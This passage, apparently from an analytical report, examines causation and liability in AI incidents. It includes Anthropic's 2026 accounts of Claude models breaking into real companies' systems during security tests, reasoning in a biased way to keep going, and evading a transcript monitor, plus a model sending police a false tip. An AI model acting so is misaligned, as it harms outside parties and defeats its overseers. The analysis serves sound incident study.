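If the first agent had not sent the status message (*S* = 0), the customer would have kept the data, so the message is a but-for cause of the loss. Its degree of responsibility is 1, the same as the deletion command's. The check on effects does not exclude the message either, because the second agent did act on it. A better log wouldn't change this finding, because the finding is true.

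An agent can get a similar result by holding back. Suppose two agents send simultaneous requests to delete the same volume. Neither request is a but-for cause of the loss. If the second agent withholds its request, the first agent's request becomes decisive. The second agent has not caused the loss, because the volume would have been deleted anyway, but it has changed how much responsibility the first agent bears.

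Du and Chen call this manufactured involvement. They simulated 600 incidents in which one party did this to another, and in all 600 the innocent party's degree of responsibility rose to 1. If an insurer charged each company according to that number, a company could shift costs to a competitor whose agent had done nothing wrong.

This is why Audita requires a breach of duty as well as causation. It judges each agent's conduct only from that agent's own messages, any required action it failed to take, and the information it had received. Posting a routine status message is not a breach, whatever another agent does in response. Audita did not find the innocent party culpable in any of the 600 incidents.

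An investigator can also identify who arranged the innocent agent's involvement by replacing the second agent's policy with a normal one declared in advance and rerunning the incident. If the status message is no longer decisive, the second agent made it decisive by departing from the normal policy.

The protection depends on the registered duties. If they don't forbid the second agent from deleting a customer's volume without authority, that agent won't be found culpable either. Du and Chen built these attacks from their own theorems, so the 600 incidents show that the software behaves as the proofs predict. Other kinds of manipulation remain untested.

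### Errors that break no duty

Suppose the access log in the disk-space case was missing a week of entries. The researcher reads the log correctly and lists the database as unused. The reviewer checks the list against the same log, as required, and approves it. The operator then deletes the database. All three agents followed the rules, but the list was wrong because the log was incomplete.

Du and Chen prove that no test of duty based only on the record can handle every such case. We might want the test to meet two requirements:

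1. It clears every agent that did its duty.
2. It catches every agent whose wrong output caused the harm.

To meet the first requirement, a test must clear the researcher because it did its duty, but to meet the second, the test must flag the researcher because its wrong list caused the loss. No test can meet both requirements as long as agents that follow the rules sometimes make mistakes.

The paper shows that, under broader assumptions, a test meeting both requirements would also have to do the agents' work. If both researchers followed the rules, the test could tell a wrong list from a right one only by working out from the record which volumes were really in use, which was the researcher's task. A record can therefore show that an agent broke no registered duty, but not that its answer was right.

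Someone with outside knowledge, such as the customer, who knows that the database was live, can supply the missing fact. The version of Audita that had access to the correct answers scored slightly worse than the version that did not, because it treated honest errors as breaches, while Du and Chen's standard does not count an honest error as culpable. A developer repairing the team would still want to know about such an error, since the next incomplete access log will lead to the same deletion.

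## Causes of AI incidents: the model, its set-up and its overseers

Accident investigators examine one event to prevent others, so they call fewer things causes than the but-for test allows. For example, the disk-space team deleted a customer's database because its access log was missing a week of entries. Under the but-for test, the gap in the log was a cause, and so were the researcher's list, the reviewer's approval and the original decision to free up disk space, but an investigator has to choose among them.

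A *root cause* is an underlying condition whose correction would prevent both this event and others like it, such as whatever stopped the log from recording. Calling something a root cause is therefore a claim about future cases as well, while a but-for finding covers only the one night. A *contributing factor* made the event more likely or its effects worse, though the event might have happened without it. If the provider had cut its backups from daily to weekly, that made a permanent loss more likely, even if nobody can show that a daily copy would have survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board uses *probable cause* for the main explanation it reaches after weighing the evidence. The board often lists contributing factors as well, and so ranks causes that the but-for test treats alike.

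In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report distinguished the probable cause from contributing factors. It gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests.

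The car's software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Better software would probably have prevented the death, as would an attentive operator, so the counterfactuals alone give no reason to rank one failure above the other. It still made sense for the board to name the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because the operator's job was to catch the failures of a system still under development. But the best place to prevent a repetition was elsewhere, and the board addressed its recommendations mainly to Uber and to public authorities, whose practices would affect later tests.

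### Security tests that reached real companies

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two explanations, six weeks apart, of the same incidents, and ranked the causes differently in each. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. In each incident, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

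In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security firm's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into another organisation's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

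The July account called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had reason to think that everything they reached was simulated, because the prompt had said so. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, also from Anthropic, withdrew part of this explanation. The company said it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now found that the models had reasoned with bias, favouring whatever reading of the evidence let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly.

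In the simplest model of these incidents, let *W* be 1 if the test machines are online, *D* be 1 if the model carries on despite signs that its targets are off limits, and *H* be 1 if the model harms an outside organisation. Then *H* = min(*W*, *D*). Both causes pass the but-for test and each has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the July and September accounts can both fit this equation and still differ about which cause deserves more attention. The equation doesn't specify what the model would have had to do differently for *D* to be 0, and the September experiments are relevant to that question.

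### Rerunning the incidents with edited evidence

Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts after changing what the models had just read. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems.

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had ignored. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions.

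However, recognising the evidence might not have been enough. The researchers reran the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the test in about 45 per cent of reruns, much as before. It abandoned its original route only after reading a line that said outright that the host was a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

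Whether the misreading caused the attack depends on which alternative belief we compare it with. If Mythos 5 had merely suspected that its targets were real, it would probably have been just as likely to continue, which suggests that recklessness was a cause. If it had been certain, it would probably have stopped, which suggests that the cause was the biased reasoning that kept it from becoming certain.

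Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: its reasoning had described the company as real, but it assumed that it had permission to access the company's system. Adding a record that showed an established business made almost no difference. The model engaged with the system in 69 per cent of reruns before the change and 67 per cent after it. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data. A prohibition from the operator reduced the figure to 0.

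The July account had treated it as encouraging that the research model stopped on its own. When the researchers restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. Anthropic notes that a model with many such chances to stop might eventually take one, but the July account had used a lucky outcome as evidence of a good policy, much as whole-episode rewards do in training.

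A working way to give up might have prevented this incident. Before it attacked anyone, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end its task. A fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working, and the model tried seven more times. When the researchers told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

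All these reruns start partway through, so the model continues from its own earlier conduct, which strongly influences what it does next. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The July account suggested that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. That may be right, since the model would see the prompt before committing to a course of action. But the reminder was much less effective after only three turns, and the original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the effect of a clear prompt might also have weakened. Testing this would require running the exercise from the start with a better prompt.

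### What each comparison blames

| What we imagine instead | What the evidence suggests | What this blames |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines are offline | The models reach no outside system | The configuration |
| The model can end an impossible task | The research model gives up in every rerun | The design of the test |
| The operator steps in at the critical moment | Opus 4.7 stops in every rerun, Mythos 5 in 90% | The lack of live supervision |
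| Another model takes over from Mythos 5 as it commits to its plan | Opus 5 never proceeds on the next turn, while Mythos 5 usually does | Mythos 5 and its training |

Each row gives a true answer that is useful to whoever can make that change. Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause", although the models' decisions came later and were closer to the harm. The company also says that Claude should behave well when other protections fail, which is a reason to keep the last row even if the first seems to offer the most obvious repair.

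The misconfiguration was a but-for cause of the four earlier incidents, but it is a poor candidate for the root cause of the whole group. Correcting it would not have prevented the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. There, unlike in Anthropic's own tests, the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

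Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for a root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find a single one. Milder forms appeared during training but did not become more common as it went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage the biased reasoning. The company also notes that many training tasks are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether a task is real may be inclined to conclude that it is simulated.

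Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed to the incident. The company had trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. It released the other, which employees found more usable. Later, the researchers took a copy of the model from the middle of training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. In simulated tests, that copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence about a tendency, but it does not show that the unreleased version would have held back in this run. Replaying the incident with that version would be a more direct test.

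The company was investigating its own product, and its first explanation was the one more favourable to the model. It has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

### Finding out late

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until July that the machines were online, although the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and reading transcripts more carefully.

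Failing to detect a past intrusion can cause later ones, though it did not cause the past one. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search had missed the transcript. The model had left the test by the same route that the research model later used. In July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts. If it had found the January transcript promptly and reacted in the same way, the later incidents would probably not have happened.

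More monitoring would not necessarily have helped. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A monitor that accepts the model's account of events is a weak backup because it can repeat the model's mistake.

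In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as models submitting sensitive forms on real websites. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while it was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the authorities criticised the company for the delay.

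The delay did not cause the false tip, and it did little damage because the website had marked the tip as spam. Had the tip reached a detective, a longer delay could have meant more police time spent on it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions are therefore a plausible but-for cause of the tip, but they did not require the model to invent a witness. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

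### Overseers who leave it to each other

Both Anthropic and Irregular could have checked whether the test machines were online. Neither caught the problem, possibly because of *diffusion of responsibility*, in which members of a group fail to deal with a problem that each would have dealt with alone. Anthropic's disclosures do not establish that this happened here. Psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s, and there is now experimental evidence of it among AI agents.

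In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, with a manager and eight coders who each wrote one part. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, because treating enough of the sick patients in the test set would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss.

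The teams missed more cases than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 points more cases than a team. Adjusting for testing reduced that advantage to 18 points, adjusting for noticing harm as well reduced it to 17, and adjusting for attempts to fix the program reduced it to 4.

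This adjustment is weaker evidence than an experiment, because runs in which an agent tried to fix the program may have differed in other ways. The language model also had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. Experiments that changed how the team worked provide better evidence. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to edit any file, the share of cases the team caught rose by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

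The explanation was weaker on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap on this task with only one of the five models. They tested only Claude models.

The but-for test also cannot separate the omissions in the sepsis teams. If any coder could have tested and repaired the complete program, all eight omissions count as causes under the test, even though each coder may have done its assigned part correctly. The manager's division of the work is a better candidate for the root cause, because it gave nobody the job of checking the whole program, and changing it improved the results. Naming a safety lead beforehand also gives an investigator a specific omission to examine.

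### When a provider has to report a causal link

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether an incident must be reported to the authorities depends partly on what the AI system caused. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in medicine or hiring, to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of the system that "directly or indirectly leads" to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

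The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

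Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, an AI system "leads" to harm if the harm would not have occurred "in its concrete form" without the system. This but-for test covers only the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A doctor's decision does not break the causal link if the doctor relied on the system's wrong reading of a scan, because the Act also covers indirect causes.

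The words "in its concrete form" make the description of the outcome more specific, so a provider could not avoid reporting by pointing to another agent's command that arrived four seconds later. But this does not help when two agents' requests take effect together, since a strict reading of the test would link neither provider to the outcome. The reasonable-likelihood standard may partly fill this gap, because a provider that does not yet know about the other request has good reason to suspect its own agent.

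Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Anthropic could test its July explanation only because it still had the models and transcripts from the incidents. Retraining a model soon after an incident might make users safer, but if the provider kept no copy of the old model, nobody could rerun the incident to find out what that model would have done with a better prompt or a working way to stop.

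## Legal causation when an AI is in the chain

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, but a claimant seeking compensation has to prove the link in court. Courts usually assess causation in two stages. The first is cause in fact, for which English and American courts normally use the but-for test on the balance of probabilities. In Tian and Pearl's terms, the probability of necessity has to exceed one half. The second is legal or proximate cause, where the court decides whether the harm is close enough to the defendant's wrong for the defendant to pay for it.

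Courts need the second stage because so many events pass the first. Suppose an engineer carelessly leaves an access token where an agent can find it. The agent uses the token to delete a customer's database, and the customer's accountant, hurrying back to the office that night because of the deletion, breaks a leg on the stairs. The engineer's carelessness is a but-for cause of both the lost data and the broken leg. A court would probably award compensation only for the data, because data loss is a foreseeable result of leaving a token exposed and a broken leg is not.

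A later act can also break the chain between the wrong and the harm. If a burglar had found the token and wiped the database out of spite, the engineer's employer could argue that the burglar's free choice was the legal cause. With an agent, the later choice comes from software, which nobody can sue. If that choice breaks the chain, the customer may have no one to sue.

### A truck in the middle of the road

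At about one in the morning, a drunk and speeding driver in Adelaide ran into a truck parked in the middle of the road, with its hazard lights on, so that its driver could unload fruit and vegetables. The trial judge held both sides responsible and made the truck's side pay 30 per cent of the damages. An appeal court decided that the drunk driver alone had caused the accident, but the High Court of Australia restored the trial judge's decision in *March v Stramare* (1991).

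Both men's conduct passes the but-for test, so the test could not settle the dispute. Most of the judges treated it as a useful guide but not the only one, and held that legal causation is a matter of common sense and can involve value judgements. Chief Justice Mason pointed out that the test fails when two causes are each sufficient, and cannot identify which later acts break the chain of causation. He reasoned that a later careless act does not break the chain if the risk of such an act is what made the earlier conduct careless. Parking in the middle of a road at night, for example, is careless partly because an inattentive driver may come along.

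Likewise, if the engineer should have kept the token away from the agent because the agent might misuse it, the agent's misuse does not break the chain of causation.

Justice McHugh agreed with the result but wanted to keep the but-for test for factual cause and treat everything else openly as a question of policy. He had a point, because an appeal to common sense can hide the value judgement that decides the case. Most Australian states have since passed statutes that separate the factual question from the policy question.

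### When courts relax the but-for test

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease after inhaling silica dust from two sources. His employer was to blame for only one of them, and nobody could show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source. The House of Lords still held the employer liable because that dust had *materially contributed* to the disease.

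According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), English courts can use this approach when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Suppose 20 companies each carelessly let an agent send 100 requests a second to a server that fails at 1,000. No agent could have brought the server down alone, and it would still have failed if any one of them had been absent. In a 2021 insurance case, the UK Supreme Court gave the similar example of 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 would have been enough.

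Two simultaneous deletion requests do not fit this description, because each is sufficient on its own to cause the deletion. To count either request as a cause, a court would have to use another test, such as the NESS test, which Wright offered as an account of what courts already do in such cases.

Sometimes nobody knows what happened. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a companion in the eye. The chance that it came from each hunter's gun was one half, just short of the "more likely than not" standard, so both would have escaped liability. The Supreme Court of California instead required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and held both liable because neither could.

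Deletion commands from two agents may arrive so close together that the log doesn't show which one emptied the volume. If both operators were careless, the rule in *Summers* would make each prove that its agent's command came second, which would give both a reason to keep better logs.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites *Summers* and *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would at least have seen what happened, so the court required the motel to disprove causation. Abungu argues that AI developers should face a similar burden when their own design choices make a system opaque.

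Such rules matter most when the claimant tries to prove that the *careless aspect* of the defendant's conduct caused the harm, a requirement that is easy to overlook and that the widow in *Barnett* could not meet. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a safety test, and its model later gives a user dangerous advice. The test would have had a 70 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and the developer would then have had a 60 per cent chance of correcting it in time (invented figures). Testing would therefore have had a 42 per cent chance of preventing the injury (0.7 × 0.6), so the claim fails on the balance of probabilities, even if the advice certainly caused the injury.

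The law professor Gabriel Weil considers this a reason for *strict liability*, which requires no proof of carelessness. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) replies that American courts already relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a class of deserving claimants. For example, if a manufacturer failed to give a warning, courts often presume that the user would have heeded one.

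Ramakrishnan also cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A woman developed a fatal lung disease after staff at a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to tell whether the overdose caused the disease or a normal dose would have caused it too. Judge Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

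This rule is generous to claimants. If a careless act raises the risk of an accident from 2 to 3 per cent, those rates establish only a probability of at least one in three that a particular accident would not have happened without the act. The rule comes close to treating a general tendency as proof of actual causation. It is easier to defend when the defendant's carelessness is also why better evidence is missing.

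### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, issued a legal statement on harms AI causes that no one intended. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that the statement is not law, but that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

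The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concludes that existing law can generally be applied to AI harms. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers the but-for test flexible enough for AI and treats opacity as a difficulty of evidence that is not unique to AI. The final version of the taskforce's statement adds that courts could in principle use material contribution when an AI harm has several causes.

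Opacity is a problem of evidence in many cases, but in others even a perfect experiment may not settle what would have happened on one occasion, as the two models of the maintenance jobs showed. A court needs only a probability above one half, so reruns will often be enough. If the reruns leave a range of probabilities that spans one half, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof.

In discussing intervening acts, the taskforce distinguishes misuse by people from the AI's own decisions. It compares a developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will misuse knives but is generally not liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation. A developer or *deployer* (a company that puts the AI to use) might still be liable for misuse if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards,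 or if the company should have prevented the misuse and could have done so. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable.

The taskforce considers developers and deployers "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", even though an AI's decision resembles the criminal's in some ways and so might be expected to break the chain too. This is partly because there might otherwise be nobody to hold responsible. The policy is sensible, but it does not follow from the causal facts, since the equations in a structural model could be the same whether a burglar or an agent used the stray token.

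The taskforce rejects *vicarious* liability for AI, the kind an employer has for an employee's wrongs, because an AI is not a legal person who could commit a wrong. Mishcon de Reya describes an exception for *non-delegable* duties, meaning those for which a person or organization remains answerable even after handing the work to someone else. A hospital's duty to treat patients safely is one example, so the hospital would probably be liable if an AI harmed one of its patients, even if the hospital had been careful in deciding to use the AI.

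The claimant's own conduct can reduce the damages without breaking the chain of causation. In the taskforce's example, a driver follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. As in *March v Stramare*, the court can divide responsibility instead of choosing one cause.

### When European courts must presume causation

The European Union has taken a different approach in its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software, including AI systems. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 10, a court must presume the causal link in either of two situations:

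1. The claimant has established that the product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
2. Even after the defendant has disclosed evidence, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, but can show that the link is likely.

In the second situation, the court can also presume the defect if the claimant shows that it is likely. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble adds that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system's particular characteristics make causation harder to prove.

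The second presumption will help claimants more in some countries than in others. In Germany, judges must normally be firmly convinced that a fact is true, so accepting a likely link is a large concession. The concession would be smaller in a country where claimants already had to show only that a fact was more likely than not.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier products. It covers individuals for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If a home user's agent deletes the family photographs, the user may have a claim under the directive. The company that lost its customer database has no such claim, because it is not an individual and used the data for business. The directive does not define a causal link, so national courts still have to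 decide how to treat two deletion requests when each was sufficient on its own.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, covered fault-based claims. It would have required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. To benefit from this presumption, the claimant had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the damage. The rule would have helped a claimant injured after a developer skipped a safety test. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so such claims still depend on national rules.

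### When the user's own act causes the harm

Several American families are suing AI companies over the deaths of people who had confided in chatbots. American courts have traditionally treated a person's deliberate suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation. The main exceptions apply when the defendant's wrongful act caused the mental state that led to the death, or when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital does. Plaintiffs therefore need to show that an exception applies to chatbots or persuade courts to adopt a broader rule.

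Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability to proceed, as MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports. At that stage a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

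The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, are suing OpenAI over his suicide. In November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers made three arguments about responsibility. ThePrint quotes them as saying his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and reports that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from before he used it. They also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports their third argument, that his misuse of the service caused his actions.

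The teenager's earlier suicidal thoughts bear on cause in fact, because he might have died anyway, but they might also have made him more vulnerable to what the chatbot wrote. The misuse argument concerns an intervening act, while the messages urging him to seek help bear mainly on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. A developer can rerun the conversation with better safeguards to see how the model would have replied, but nobody can observe how the teenager would have responded. Rules like the one in *Zuchowicz* could decide whether such a claim reaches a jury.

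Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be handled together. The order is procedural and does not address causation. Tech Justice Law, which represents claimants, announced three more suits in October 2026.

In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal suit whether it contributed to the suicide. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit to wait for the state suit. The two suits could end differently even if the same conversations contributed to both deaths. The mother was the victim of someone else's crime,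 so a court might ask whether OpenAI should have guarded against violence to others. In the federal suit, the person who died was the user, and his own conduct could count against the claim.

OpenAI is also defending a suit by a widow who claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument resembles the taskforce's knife analogy. Ramakrishnan, however, cites an established American principle that a crime does not break the chain of causation if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In 2008, the Florida Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal misuse. A general-purpose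 chatbot is much less obviously dangerous than anthrax, so the widow's case may depend on what the gunman typed and what OpenAI's systems could have detected.

### Who "accesses" a website when an agent does it

Some laws apply only to the person who performs a particular act, so causing the act is not enough. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Act because the AI assistant in its Comet browser entered customers' Amazon accounts and shopped for them at their request. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district court issued an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, finding that Amazon had not authorised the access, even though its customers had permitted it.

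On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside, holding that the user, not the AI tool, accesses Amazon's site (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

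Under the but-for test, the customer's request and Perplexity's instructions are both causes of what the assistant does on Amazon's site. The test provides no basis for choosing which one counts as accessing the site, so the court had to interpret the statute. The ruling is therefore little help to a developer in a negligence case, where a defendant can be liable for harm that occurred through someone else's act.

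The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the decision covers only the facts of this case. The court, which heard the case before any trial, did not decide whether a developer might control another agent closely enough to be the one accessing a site, or whether Perplexity had authorisation.

### What a developer has to foresee

In an American negligence case, foreseeability can matter at three points. In most states, the judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. The jury then considers it when deciding whether the defendant was careless, and again when deciding proximate cause. A developer may argue at each point that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do.

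The strength of that argument depends on how we describe the harm, just as but-for verdicts depend on how we describe the outcome. In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Anyone could foresee that a scheduling error might kill a patient, but hardly anyone could foresee that this agent's planning would interact with this hospital's data to delay this patient's surgery.

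Abungu worries most about the duty stage, where a judge can dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. That risk is greatest in states such as New York, whose courts look closely at the particular facts when deciding whether a duty exists. Abungu proposes that, when deciding duty, judges there should treat any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable. Juries would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. The proposal does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the owner of the lost database.

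The main justification is that developers chose to build opaque systems for accuracy and efficiency when they could have used more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees. Abungu responds to the objection that unpredictability is a property of the technology by arguing that adopting such technology is itself a choice. That is fair, but developers may have fewer options than this implies. Nobody knows how to build a capable general-purpose agent from decision trees, so the realistic alternative to releasing an unpredictable agent may be releasing none.

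Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can already deal with that choice. Releasing a model despite a substantial risk of dangerous behaviour can itself be careless, even if nobody can predict the form the behaviour will take. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, a defence that might even lead a jury to award punitive damages. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan does propose other changes to negligence law, including one that would let a claimant reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime.

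Weil is less confident in negligence law. Weil argues that if no known precaution would have prevented the behaviour, a court cannot identify one that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to carry on an activity at all, and quotes an English judge's remark in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) that nobody should play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk.

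Few of these suits have got far, so the absence of the defence from past cases is limited evidence. OpenAI already argues in the Florida case that it could not have foreseen a *user's* plans. Abungu's rule would also do little harm if Ramakrishnan is right, since judges would let most of these claims proceed anyway.

Strict liability would not remove the need to prove cause in fact. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack carried out with a model that anyone can download. The victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used. A developer that runs the model on its own servers, by contrast, can log what users do. The need to prove causation can therefore favor developers who release models in the riskier way. Under negligence law, a developer at least has to consider that a jury may find that choice careless.

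### How people divide causation between user, AI and developer

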